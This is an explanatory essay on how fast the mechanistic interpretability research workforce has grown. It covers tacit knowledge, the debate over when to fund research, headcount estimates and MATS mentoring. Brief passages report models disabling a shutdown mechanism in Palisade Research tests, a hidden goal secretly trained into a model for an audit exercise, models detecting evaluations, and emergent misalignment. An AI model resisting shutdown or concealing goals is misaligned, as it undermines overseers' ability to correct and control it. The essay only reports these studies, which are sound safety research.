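# Tacit knowledge and the growth of the mechanistic interpretability workforce

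## What is mechanistic interpretability, and why does it matter how fast its workforce can grow?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal representations and computations. A neural network is a program made of simple arithmetic and billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers choose a training procedure and supply data, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to improve the network's outputs, so nobody sets them by hand. As a result, anyone with access to the network can read every parameter, and every intermediate number it produces while it runs (its activations), and still have no idea what the numbers mean.

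*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces attempts to make sense of neural networks back to the 1980s and earlier. The field in its present form grew out of work published in 2020 by Chris Olah and colleagues, who treated image-recognition networks as meaningful features connected by understandable algorithms. Others applied the approach to language models, the systems behind chatbots. The field grew from a handful of people around 2020 to hundreds by 2025.

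Much of the interest comes from safety. A developer who only watches a model's behaviour learns little about what it will do in unfamiliar situations, and current models can often tell when they are being tested. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets the field the goals of monitoring systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, predicting their behaviour and altering their mechanisms. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has lowered his hopes for the field. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that the ambition of fully understanding a model had not worked out, and that no method, including interpretability, would guarantee that a model is not deceptive. He still thinks the field has a high chance of being a "medium big deal".

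### Terms, and a day's work

A *feature* is a property that a network represents internally, often as a direction in the space of its activations. As a fellow at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors, Andy Arditi led a project that found a single direction for a chat model's refusal of harmful requests. A *circuit* is a group of features and the computation that connects them. Nanda studied a small network that had learned clock arithmetic (where 9 plus 5 makes 2), and found a circuit that adds numbers using Fourier transforms and trigonometric identities. He had no idea it would be there until he looked.

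A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity. For example, a probe can detect that a request is harmful even when clever wording has got it past the model's refusals. Researchers have to know what to look for before they train a probe, but not before they train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features, ideally ones a person can interpret. In an exercise at the AI company Anthropic, several teams looked for a goal that colleagues had secretly trained into a model, and a team with an SAE found it first. *Activation patching* means copying internal activity from one run of a model into another to see which parts cause a behaviour. To find where a model stores the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball, a researcher can run it on a question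 about Jordan and on one about the baseball player Babe Ruth, swap activity between the runs one chunk at a time, and see which chunks change the answer.

That example is close to what a researcher does in a day. The swapping takes a modest amount of code, but it is harder to decide what a result means. As Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a model does several things at once with a question about Jordan. It retrieves the fact, but the word "Jordan" alone also makes "basketball" a likelier answer, and basketball is a common sport anyway. A chunk that changes the answer might be doing any of this. So the researcher tries other names, other wordings and a control in which nothing should happen, and the finding may look weaker by the end of the day. Sharkey and colleagues divide this kind of reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts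 do, and testing those hypotheses. When a test fails, the researcher returns to one of the first two steps.

Researchers fall into the same traps in published work. In a well-known paper, David Bau's group altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then gave train directions to Rome for visiting the tower. According to Nanda, later work showed that the edit had probably just overpowered the old fact, although it had looked like a replacement. If you mention the tower in passing and then ask the edited model where Barack Obama was born, it answers Rome.

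Researchers use "research taste" to mean the judgement that guides open-ended decisions, such as which problem to choose and which anomaly to pursue. It includes trying the plain method first and knowing when to stop. For example, Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behaviour, had given models ten easy maths problems and shown them disabling the mechanism that was about to shut them down partway through. Sen Rajamanoharan, on Nanda's team, began by reading a model's written reasoning, where the shutdown appeared mainly as an obstacle to finishing the task. He changed the instructions to make allowing the shutdown a higher priority than finishing, and the resistance fell to zero. The project ended there, without anyone examining the model's activations.

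Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not put into words, or cannot, so others learn it mainly through practice and contact with people who have it. Codified knowledge is set down in papers, courses, code or data, so people can use it without meeting its author. For example, the steps of activation patching are codified, but a researcher's sense that a patching result looks too clean may be tacit.

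### Can the money wait?

A donor who wants more interpretability research can pay for it now, or invest the money and fund a larger effort closer to the arrival of powerful AI. People with fortunes in AI companies face this choice on a large scale. Some think donors can wait, because a later, better-funded effort can hire the people it needs. Others think that some research has to happen in sequence and that researchers take years to train, so a larger budget spent late buys less research than its size suggests.

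There is a good case for waiting. One of the best statements of it is the philosopher Toby Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, which also supplies much of the case against. Ord imagined someone who spends a decade on making AI safer, then finds that she worked on the wrong part of the problem or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. He called this nearsightedness, because threats are harder to make out the further off they are. Later researchers see the real systems, have better tools and waste less work. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. There are examples of nearsightedness in interpretability too. Researchers at first expected single neurons to have single meanings, which Nanda says proved a lot less true than they had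 thought.

The economist Robin Hanson was blunter in 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He gave the example of asking people in the year 1000 to build a field for studying nuclear war. He argued that because knowledge improves and saved resources grow, a field should be built just before it is needed. Hanson also believed that human-level AI was at least a century away. His rule still holds without that assumption, but applying it then requires an estimate of how long a field takes to build, which he did not give.

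Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2026 podcast conversation between Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson, has the most recent version. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. MacAskill and Davidson think investments made now could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times, and that AI systems able to replace human workers would remove the hiring bottleneck. Interpretability is among the fields in which they would have AI systems do the research. MacAskill worries, though, that the plan might fail if scaling up well depends on real-world learning that happens one step at a time and that more thinking can't speed up.

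Simple spending models ignore the time it takes to turn money into research. Under the model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, a funder should spend 5% of its money a year if powerful AI is a decade off, and nothing for fifty years if it is a century off. The model assumes that money becomes research immediately, which the essay acknowledges is unrealistic. This assumption hardly matters if the funder has a century, but if it has only a decade, the delay could be its main difficulty.

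Ord's essay also lists kinds of labour that are worth more early. Training is one, because a person who learns a skill sooner has longer to use it. Recruitment is another, and he guessed that an early hour of it could well produce a hundred hours of work later. A third is work with serial depth, meaning that its stages must be done in order, like building the storeys of a skyscraper. He was least certain of this factor, and the business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most. His advice was to train and recruit first and leave most direct research for later. Anyone who cites him in favour of early interpretability research therefore has to argue that people get trained by doing the research. He also wrote twelve years ago, when surveyed experts expected human-level AI around 2040 or 2050. In an addendum, Ord credits Owen Cotton-Barratt with a further reason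 to do some research early, which is that if the danger comes sooner than expected, few people will have worked on it and each additional unit of work will have counted for more.

In 2022 Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put far more weight on work that has to be done in sequence. He was writing about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, and he distinguished parallel research, which more people can finish sooner, from serial research, which takes just as long however many people join. In his toy model, the whole problem takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each, whatever the budget. If powerful AI is 26 years away, an event that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes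 all the parallel research, because 24 years is too short for the serial research. Soares was also pessimistic because he had tried several ways of getting people capable of leading research to speed one another up, and none had worked. Each new person tended to start in a new direction.

The numbers are invented, and the model doesn't fit interpretability neatly, because the field involves both parallel and serial work. Soares's clearest example of parallel work was many people using good transparency tools to study an artificial mind, which is a fair description of much of the field. He classed the search for the right concepts as serial work. A hundred people can train probes on a hundred models at the same time, but somebody had to work out that meaning often sits in directions rather than single neurons before it made sense to build SAEs to look for those directions.

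Trammell (2026) generalises this idea in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output, but two research teams that write the same paper contribute only one paper's worth of research. Useful research effort is therefore roughly min(*R*, *P*), where *R* is the researchers and their equipment, and *P* is the amount of research effort that existing methods can divide up, coordinate and recombine. Money raises *R* directly but raises *P* only through further research, which takes time. Trammell thinks a shortage of research inputs has usually been the tighter limit in the past, which is a point in favour of late funding.

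Even work that can be divided perfectly needs people who can do it. *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?* describes a hypothetical local group that takes two years to develop good programmes, two to expand and five to run them. Its members then need five years to become capable researchers and do effective research for another five. The total of nineteen years runs to the last member's last year of work, so the first recruits would be ready much earlier. The figure that matters for the dispute is the five years it takes to become a capable researcher, which the essay assumes. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argues similarly that organisations need calendar time to find out what works and to earn trust. MacAskill's draft had a large donor giving perhaps 5% of the current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund,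 which has a stake in the answer because its business is distributing grants, would raise that to 30 to 50%.

### The argument in four premises

Applied to interpretability, the claim that late money buys less needs four things to be true:

1. Important research skills are tacit.
2. Those skills pass mainly through mentors, experienced researchers who regularly supervise less experienced ones on real projects.
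3. Mentors cannot be multiplied quickly.
4. The skills will still be needed when the money comes.

Evidence can bear on each of these assumptions, and the consequences depend on which one is false. If the important skills are codified, newcomers can learn them by reading, and a rich funder can hire quick learners at any time. If the skills are tacit but people can learn them alone, by running experiments and finding out what breaks, late entrants would still need time. But thousands of them could practise at once, so the funder would face a delay but no limit on numbers. That limit comes from the need for mentors, who each have only so many hours for supervision. Mentors were once trainees themselves, so their supply in any year depends on how many people entered the field some years before, unless programmes or software let existing mentors train more people. The whole argument also fails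 if methods have changed so much by then that veterans have no advantage over beginners, or if AI systems do the research themselves.

The late funder has to find an equivalent researcher, meaning a late entrant who, when the work has to happen, can do what a researcher who started years earlier can do. Only ability at that time matters, so someone who learns in two years what took a pioneer six is equivalent. So is someone who never learns the pioneer's older techniques, if the work no longer requires them. A newcomer who trains probes competently but cannot tell a finding from an artefact is not equivalent if the job requires telling them apart.

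Headcount cannot show whether such people exist, because it counts a trainee in the first month the same as a research lead, who can set a direction, run projects without supervision and supervise others. Soares allowed for this in his toy model, writing that the 900 parallel person-years would more realistically take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. That is 18,000 person-years of employment for 900 of useful work, or 5%. The 5% is hypothetical, like the rest of the model, but a field's headcount would be the same if the true figure were 1% or 50%.

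## How many people have worked in the field since 2020, and where?

In March 2020 six researchers at OpenAI published an essay in Distill, an online machine learning journal, about studying a neural network's neurons and connections one at a time. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) reports that they had spent thousands of hours on individual neurons. A full-time year is about 2,000 hours, so the evidence for the new approach came from perhaps a few person-years of study. The essay opened a series called the Circuits thread, which ran until April 2021. Distill asks people to cite the thread under the names of all nine participants: the six who wrote the essay (Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter) plus Chelsea Voss, Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim.

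Other people followed the work without writing any of it. In the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) reported that the thread's Slack channel had more than 300 members and about 20 active participants, and that about 10 researchers at several institutions were working on circuits projects. His team at OpenAI, Clarity, had five people. So the field in 2020 had anywhere from 5 to more than 300 people, depending on who is counted, and every later count has the same problem.

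### From one team to many

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calls Olah one of the first people to attempt a systematic programme for opening up neural networks. He admits that what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic colours his account. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), two researchers from language processing, recount in *Mechanistic?*, their critical history of the field, that people from the Circuits thread went to Anthropic and in 2021 switched from image networks to transformers, the type of network behind chatbots.

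Author lists are a poor guide to the size of the Anthropic team. One of its 2022 interpretability papers has more than two dozen authors, including Amodei, who was running the company. The list is more useful for seeing who was new. Olah is the only one of the nine Circuits participants on it. A productive team may therefore have formed around very few people with experience of this kind of work.

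Neel Nanda was one of the newcomers. In February 2023, the host of the podcast AXRP introduced him as a Cambridge graduate who had done several research internships before working with Olah at Anthropic. He had then left to do independent research and write teaching materials, and was about to join the language model interpretability team at DeepMind, now Google DeepMind. He expected to be an ordinary researcher there, but the team's leader stepped down and Nanda took over without management experience. About 50 people have trained under him at MATS, according to its *Neel Nanda* page. Dozens of later researchers are therefore connected to a five-person team at OpenAI by two steps of supervision, from Olah to Nanda and from Nanda to his fellows.

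Some of those fellows went on to universities. By the end of 2025, Andy Arditi, who led the MATS project on refusal, was a doctoral student at Northeastern University in Boston, where David Bau has his group. Max Tegmark leads a group at MIT, and Martin Wattenberg leads one at Harvard. By 2024 the area had enough researchers for a regional meeting. The programme of NEMI's *New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Series* (2024) lists a welcome by Tegmark and an opening keynote by Wattenberg. Mor Geva, who came from natural language processing, works at Tel Aviv University.

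Several of these people have more than one employer, which makes them hard to count by organisation. Geva was also a visiting researcher at Google in 2024. NeurIPS's *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2025) lists Wattenberg as both a Harvard professor and a principal research scientist at Google DeepMind, so counts of company teams and university groups could both include him.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open language models, has done interpretability research alongside its other work. Timaeus, a nonprofit founded in 2023, specialises in it. Transluce, another nonprofit, and Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability as a product, followed in 2024. The organisations had spread far from San Francisco by the time Sharkey and colleagues wrote their survey of open problems in January 2025. The survey has more than two dozen authors, including three from Anthropic, two from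 Google DeepMind and six from Apollo Research, a London group better known for testing whether models deceive people.

The survey that Barez and colleagues published in November 2026 has 27 authors from 18 institutions, including the universities of Oxford and Edinburgh, three Israeli universities, a Max Planck institute in Germany and Mila in Montreal. Only one author lists Anthropic, alongside MIT, and none lists Google DeepMind. An author list is a biased sample because people invite collaborators they know. Still, nobody could have assembled this one in 2020, when nearly everyone who used the term "mechanistic interpretability" worked for one company or talked to its staff on Slack.

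### A count of full-time workers

The most detailed headcount is in a forum post, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which covers all technical AI safety research, including interpretability. It lists 70 technical organisations, with a founding year, a research category and an estimated number of full-time equivalents (FTEs, where two half-time workers count as one) for each. Sixty-seven were still active in 2025, with an estimated 604 FTEs between them. An exponential curve fitted to the years from 2010 to 2025 gives growth of 21% a year, which would double the workforce about every three and a half years.

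Ten of the organisations are in the interpretability category:

| Organisation | Founded | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 40 |
| David Bau's group | 2022 | 12 |
| Max Tegmark's group | 2022 | 5 |
| Timaeus | 2023 | 8 |
| Goodfire | 2024 | 29 |
| Transluce | 2024 | 15 |
| Tilde | 2024 | 5 |
| Guide Labs | 2024 | 4 |
| Simplex | 2024 | 2 |
| Decode Research | 2024 | 2 |

Adding up these rows of the post's table gives 122 FTEs. Almost half of them, 57, are at organisations founded in 2024.

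The individual numbers are rough estimates. The author looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made what the post's comments describe as an intuitive guess. Each organisation also gets only one category, however varied its work. Google DeepMind's 30 FTEs are under "miscellaneous", so the 122 excludes Nanda's team, one of the best known in the field. A commenter thought the company had more than 40 safety staff. The 122 also leaves out Apollo Research, which is under evaluations, and EleutherAI, which is under language model safety. The same rule can also inflate the total. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count as interpretability, although the author meant that figure to include people doing the company's other safety research.

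The table omits most academics. It has no row for Geva's group, Wattenberg's group, or the group led by Yonatan Belinkov at the Technion in Israel, who has studied the insides of language models since 2017. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a university group in Berkeley, objected that the post counts people at organisations that brand themselves as AI safety organisations. Many academics do the same work without that brand. The table gives CHAI 10 FTEs, which he called a major undercount; he estimated 18. He also said that Chinese groups were notably absent. The post's author accepted the point about branding.

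The dataset is least reliable for past years, because it gives each organisation its 2025 size in every year since it was founded. For the ten interpretability rows, this method gives 40 FTEs in 2021, 57 in 2022, 65 in 2023 and 122 in 2024. It implies that Anthropic had 40 safety researchers in the year it opened. It gives zero for 2020, because OpenAI is in another category and Olah's team there isn't counted. Inflating the early years makes growth look slower than it was, so the 21% is also too low. A reader who had been around in 2015 objected that the figure of about 50 for that year was too high and said he would have guessed 30 at most. The author agreed and gave the use of 2025 sizes as the reason.

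Another commenter noticed that the post's estimates for past years were higher than those in its 2022 predecessor, as new entries often turned out to be people who had already been working for years. Extrapolating from this, the commenter suggested that the present figure was too low by 50 to 100%. The author replied that the new version included more organisations, but also dropped an earlier assumption that organisations start with one person and grow steadily, so some of the revision came from the change in method. If the interpretability figure were too low by the same 50 to 100%, the total would be between about 180 and 245 FTEs. Both the original figure and this correction are rough, but the true total is probably above 122 because the count leaves out Google DeepMind and most universities.

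Olah counted about 10 interpretability researchers in 2020. Growth from that number to 122 FTEs in 2025 works out to about 65% a year, three times the fitted rate for technical safety as a whole. The two counts aren't quite comparable, since some of Olah's ten were presumably part-time, but interpretability would still have grown faster even if the counts were off by a good deal. Any limits on training interpretability researchers did not prevent a twelvefold increase in headcount in five years.

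### Papers, databases and workshops

Counting papers avoids guessing from staff pages. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) analysed 80,814 papers that five leading conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025. Software picked out key phrases, mainly from titles and authors' own keywords, and the researchers merged different wordings of the same topic. They counted 13 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The conferences also grew, from 12,121 papers in 2023 to 19,800 in 2025, so the field's share rose from about one paper in 900 to one in 200.

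Khanbayov and Kurban think the topic could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027. This forecast is uncertain, because in their own test of the method, only 19 of the 71 topics it flagged in 2022 as about to take off did so.

The 2023 figure also undercounts the research being done at the time. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that until the middle of that year most of the community's findings appeared on blogs and forums, on Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. Some members argued against publishing because they feared it would help people build more dangerous systems. Part of the later jump in papers therefore comes from people who were already in the field and began submitting their work to conferences. Nanda and the other organisers of the first academic workshop acknowledged the delay in *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), which described the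 event as a "lagging indicator" of the field's academic legitimacy.

Database searches give much smaller numbers. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched Web of Science, a large index of scholarly publications, for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. They explain that such a search misses blog posts and work whose authors don't use the phrase. It can also catch papers from other sciences, where "mechanistic" has an older meaning. The Web of Science results were accurate but sparse, while most of the results from PubMed, the medical database, had nothing to do with explaining neural networks. One combined a mechanistic model of brain tumours with machine learning.

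The workshop held in July 2024 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna shows how sparse the coverage is. It received more than 140 submissions, and its ICML page reports 93 accepted papers (ICML, 2024). Depending on what is counted, it is therefore correct to say that the field produced 23 publications, 27 conference papers or 93 workshop papers that year.

These counts can't be added together, because the same piece of research can appear in a workshop count, a conference count and, a year later, a database. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's call for its 2026 edition, welcomed papers that the main conference had already accepted and papers under review at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference.

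Attendance has also grown. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for the 2026 edition, that more than 600 people attended the second workshop, at NeurIPS in San Diego in December 2025. Boston University (2026) reports over 100 submissions and nearly 300 attendees for the third New England regional meeting, which it hosted in August 2026.

The third international workshop took place in Seoul in July 2026, and submissions more than doubled in the seven months since San Diego. The number of submissions is no longer a useful guide to the number of researchers, because a language model can now produce something resembling a paper in an afternoon. The programme chairs found that a noticeable share of the submissions looked like careless AI-generated text. Although the chairs are specialists in the subject, they often read an abstract three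 times without working out what it claimed. They rejected the clearest cases without review, but others reached the reviewers.

Whether "hundreds" of people worked in the field by 2025 depends on what counts as working in it. The attendance of 600 in San Diego is evidence of wide interest, but a workshop audience includes students looking for a topic and researchers visiting from other workshops. The ICML workshop had welcomed everyone regardless of research experience. Flying to San Diego takes more commitment than joining a Slack channel, so the 2020 ratio of 30 onlookers to each researcher is surely too high here, but some lower ratio still applies.

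The conference papers are better evidence. Machine learning papers usually have several authors (the one on refusal had seven). If the 100 papers from 2025 had four authors each, they would list 400 names, some of them repeated, not counting anyone who published only at workshops or on blogs. "Hundreds" is therefore a fair description of how many people contributed to research that year. The evidence supports an estimate of 100 to 250 full-time jobs.

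### Did the field begin in 2020?

All of this growth is measured from the Circuits thread, a starting point many researchers would dispute. By 2020, people in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text, had been studying the insides of language models for at least four years. In 2018 they started BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the subject. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that it immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2020 the ACL gave interpretability its own track at the main conference.

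The two communities developed separately because Olah's started with images. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced an image classifier's answer. Researchers were losing confidence in saliency maps at the time, and the study of circuits was new within computer vision. When the Circuits researchers and their followers moved to language models in 2021, other researchers were already training probes on those models, looking for neurons that track sentiment or syntax, and altering internal activity to test the effect.

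The history of activation patching shows how confused the credit became. Two groups of researchers applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. In his popular 2022 guide, Nanda traced it to a later paper from Bau's group, which edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. He classed the technique as mechanistic interpretability, but not the paper. He gave no strict definition of the field, but said it "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste. Jacob Andreas, who studies language models at MIT, suspected that the distinction depended mainly on the authors' social network.

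Saphra and Wiegreffe more or less agree. They find four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" in use, and each would give a different headcount. The strictest covers only research that identifies causes inside a network, which excludes much of what the field publishes. A looser technical meaning covers any study of a model's internals, and by that standard the field was well under way in 2016. A social meaning covers work from the community that formed around Olah's ideas and the AI safety movement, and it is the only one that gives a field of about ten people in 2020. The broadest meaning covers all interpretability research. When Saphra and Wiegreffe sorted papers into the two communities for their history, they went by how the lead authors had entered the field.

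The last meaning has been gaining ground, and Saphra and Wiegreffe are frank about why. Students want to work on mechanistic interpretability and need supervisors. Charities have given millions of dollars in grants for it. Researchers who have studied the internals of language models for years can adopt the new name without changing anything else, and many have. By 2026 the two communities had merged considerably. Naomi Saphra co-wrote the survey by Barez and colleagues, as did Yanai Elazar and Hassan Sajjad, who were both publishing on the internals of language models by 2021 as part of the older community. BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* page for 2025 lists a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, the method that Anthropic's team helped to make famous. BlackboxNLP accepted 28 full papers that year, fewer than a third of what the ICML workshop accepted in 2024, although the ICML figure also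 includes short papers.

Some of the growth since 2020 is relabelling, but probably not most of it. If researchers had only swapped one name for another, use of the older name should have declined. But Khanbayov and Kurban found that the plain keyword "interpretability" also grew, to 4.4 times its 2022 level within three years. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who have every reason to stress continuity, credit the newer community with much of the recent growth in interpretability research. They say many of its members came from outside language processing or from outside machine learning altogether, often through MATS. Nobody seems to have measured how many people in the field are beginners, how many moved over from nearby fields, and how many changed only their label.

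The three groups take very different amounts of time to become useful, which matters to a late funder. A language researcher who was training probes in 2018 had already encountered a common problem in the field. Around then, several teams found that a badly designed probe could seem to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained network, and others later developed controls for this. Someone with that experience needs little preparation to do good mechanistic interpretability work. A field can grow very fast while it is recruiting such people, but it can recruit each of them only once. Growth of 65% a year is therefore weak evidence about how quickly anyone can train a beginner.

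The quarrel between the communities also shows that writing knowledge down doesn't guarantee that newcomers will find it. The language researchers had published their results, but Belinkov complained in 2023 that a prominent paper from the newer community ignored about five years of work on its topic, including better methods for comparison, and Andreas joked about the time of year when everyone reinvents probing. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the problem to popular guides to the field, whose reading lists tended to begin in 2021 or 2022. A newcomer who read everything on the list would still not have heard of the earlier work, though a supervisor from the older community could have quickly told them about it.

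The starting date also determines how many veterans there are. If the field began with the Circuits thread, only the 10 to 20 people active in 2020 could have had five years' experience by 2025, and some of them had left for other work or had never been full-time. Any plan that needs experienced supervisors would have to draw on that group and the somewhat larger number who joined in 2021 and 2022. If the language researchers count, there are several times as many possible supervisors, and many of them work in universities, where supervising newcomers is part of the job.

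## What do training programmes such as MATS teach, and what becomes of the people they train?

Most people now enter AI safety research through a fellowship. MATS, the best documented of these fellowships, had 631 alumni by August 2026. Only some of them work on interpretability, because MATS covers all of AI safety, including policy and biosecurity.

### From application to extension

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026. Applicants first described their background and motivation, and a language model screened out the clearly unsuitable, leaving 1,991. Language models then scored the remaining applicants against written criteria. For experimental research, research skills made up half the score, technical execution (machine learning, software and mathematics) 35%, and soft skills 15%. Mentors saw 804 of the applications,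 interviewed some applicants or set them work tests, and ranked the 189 they would consider taking. MATS made offers to 126 of them, 5.7% of all applicants, and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

MATS can't predict very well which applicants will do good work. An internal analysis by MATS (2026) compared application data from three cohorts with the ratings that mentors later gave the fellows. The application data explained 8% of the variation in ratings in one cohort, 34% in the next and 26% in the third. Scores on a coding test helped predict who got in but had almost no correlation with the ratings, partly because only people who got in have ratings, and their scores vary less than those of all applicants. Even so, MATS probably turns away many people who would have done as well as those it admits.

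Fellows work full time on a research project for ten to twelve weeks, usually in Berkeley or London. MATS runs seminars and workshops but has no set course of study. According to MATS, the fellow and mentor usually settle on a project in the early weeks. The fellow then writes a research plan, and presents a poster at the end of the programme. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and some mentors give two or three. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS employee who helps with plans, deadlines and stalled projects.

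About three-quarters of fellows continue into a paid extension of six to twelve months, during which MATS expects them to work largely on their own. To get in, they need their mentor's endorsement and a good blind review of their earlier work. Roughly 80% of applicants get in. The initial programme lasts twelve weeks, but with the extension most fellows spend between nine and fifteen months at MATS. MATS calculates that the extension accounts for about 60% of all the time fellows spend there.

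MATS is cheap by the standards of a large donor. For the main phase of its winter 2027 programme, it offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing. For 120 fellows, that comes to about $5 million, not counting housing, food, travel and staff.

### Neel Nanda's stream

MATS calls a group of fellows working on one mentor's research agenda a stream. Nanda's is the best known in interpretability, and he runs his own selection for it. In his call for applications for winter 2026, *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me* (Nanda, 2025), he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and to write up what they learned. He looks for a clear hypothesis and the evidence for and against it, and ideally wants to learn something new. He encourages applicants to use language models, which MATS bans from its general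 application unless a task explicitly allows them.

About 32 applicants then get five weeks of paid online training. For three weeks they study part-time, go to talks and try research projects lasting a few days, and for the last two they work full-time in pairs on a research sprint. The eight or so people with the best sprints go on to the twelve-week phase in Berkeley, where each pair writes a paper, and they often stay on for an extension. Nanda meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, which for four pairs is 72 hours of scheduled meetings over the twelve weeks, or 18 hours per paper. He also answers messages, so the total time is higher, but it is still a small part of his working year.

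Of the other 24 or so, five found another MATS mentor in the summer 2025 round, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. Arthur Conmy, a former fellow who now mentors for MATS, interviews people from the sprint whom Nanda has no room for.

By August 2025 Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and, by his count, supervised more than 30 MATS papers and 15 papers at top conferences. MATS now puts the number of fellows at about 60. Besides the project on refusal, his fellows wrote the first paper on transcoders, a relative of the SAE that imitates the computation in part of a network. The paper came out nine months before Anthropic's better-known work on transcoders. Other fellows used SAEs to study hallucination and showed that models internally represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing.

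Two of the summer 2025 fellows, Anna Soligo and Ed Turner, worked on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow, such as writing buggy code, makes it behave badly in general. According to MATS's summary of their project (2025), they found evidence that general bad behaviour is a more stable and efficient solution for the network to learn than the narrow kind. Five of Nanda's eight fellows that summer started with little experience of mechanistic interpretability, and some of those five had contributed to research on emergent misalignment by the middle of the programme. A well-chosen newcomer under close supervision can therefore help produce new results within months.

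Not all fellows are complete newcomers, however. Nanda gives the backgrounds of 33 fellows from four recent cohorts, including nine doctoral students or recent PhDs in machine learning, seven undergraduates, five former software engineers and two former quantitative traders. Some fellows arrive with several good interpretability papers, as Conmy did.

Conmy now leads a team under Nanda at Google DeepMind, and two other alumni lead research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Nanda counts seven alumni doing interpretability research at leading AI companies. At least three of the 50 alumni now lead research teams, and one of those three was an experienced researcher when he arrived. The number of team leads may well be higher, because Nanda was listing highlights and many of the 50 had only recently finished.

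Nanda's selection task also favours different people from MATS's central scoring. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* found 23 of his trainees among the general applicants for summer 2026. Fourteen had scored too low to pass the central filter, but eight of them were still on some mentor's ranked list, possibly Nanda's own. Of the nine who had passed, five were on a list, almost the same proportion. In this very small sample, the central score made no visible difference to whether a mentor wanted someone Nanda had trained.

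The stream has hardly grown. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) announced about 32 places for the online phase, the same as in the previous round.

### More mentors, but not more interpretability fellows

MATS as a whole has grown, mainly by adding mentors. The table uses MATS's own figures, from its pages for individual cohorts such as *Winter 2023*, *Winter 2024* and *Summer 2025*. The table omits the small first cohort of 2021-22 and the summer 2023 cohort.

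| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2022-23 | 58 | 17 | 3.4 |
| Winter 2023-24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | 2.3 |
| Winter 2024-25 | about 80 | about 40 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Winter 2026 | 87 | over 50 | about 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 (as announced) | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

Between winter 2023-24 and summer 2026, the number of MATS fellows roughly doubled while the number of mentors grew fivefold. Applications rose from 878 for winter 2024-25 to 2,210 for summer 2026, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. MATS began running three cohorts a year in 2026, according to its announcement that spring.

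There are 1.2 fellows per mentor, but many mentors supervise part-time alongside a research job, and some only assist on a project that someone else leads. At the minimum of one hour each, 120 fellows need 120 hours of mentoring a week, which three people working full time could supply if they knew enough to supervise every project. The increase from 20 mentors to 100 therefore added much less supervision than it appears to.

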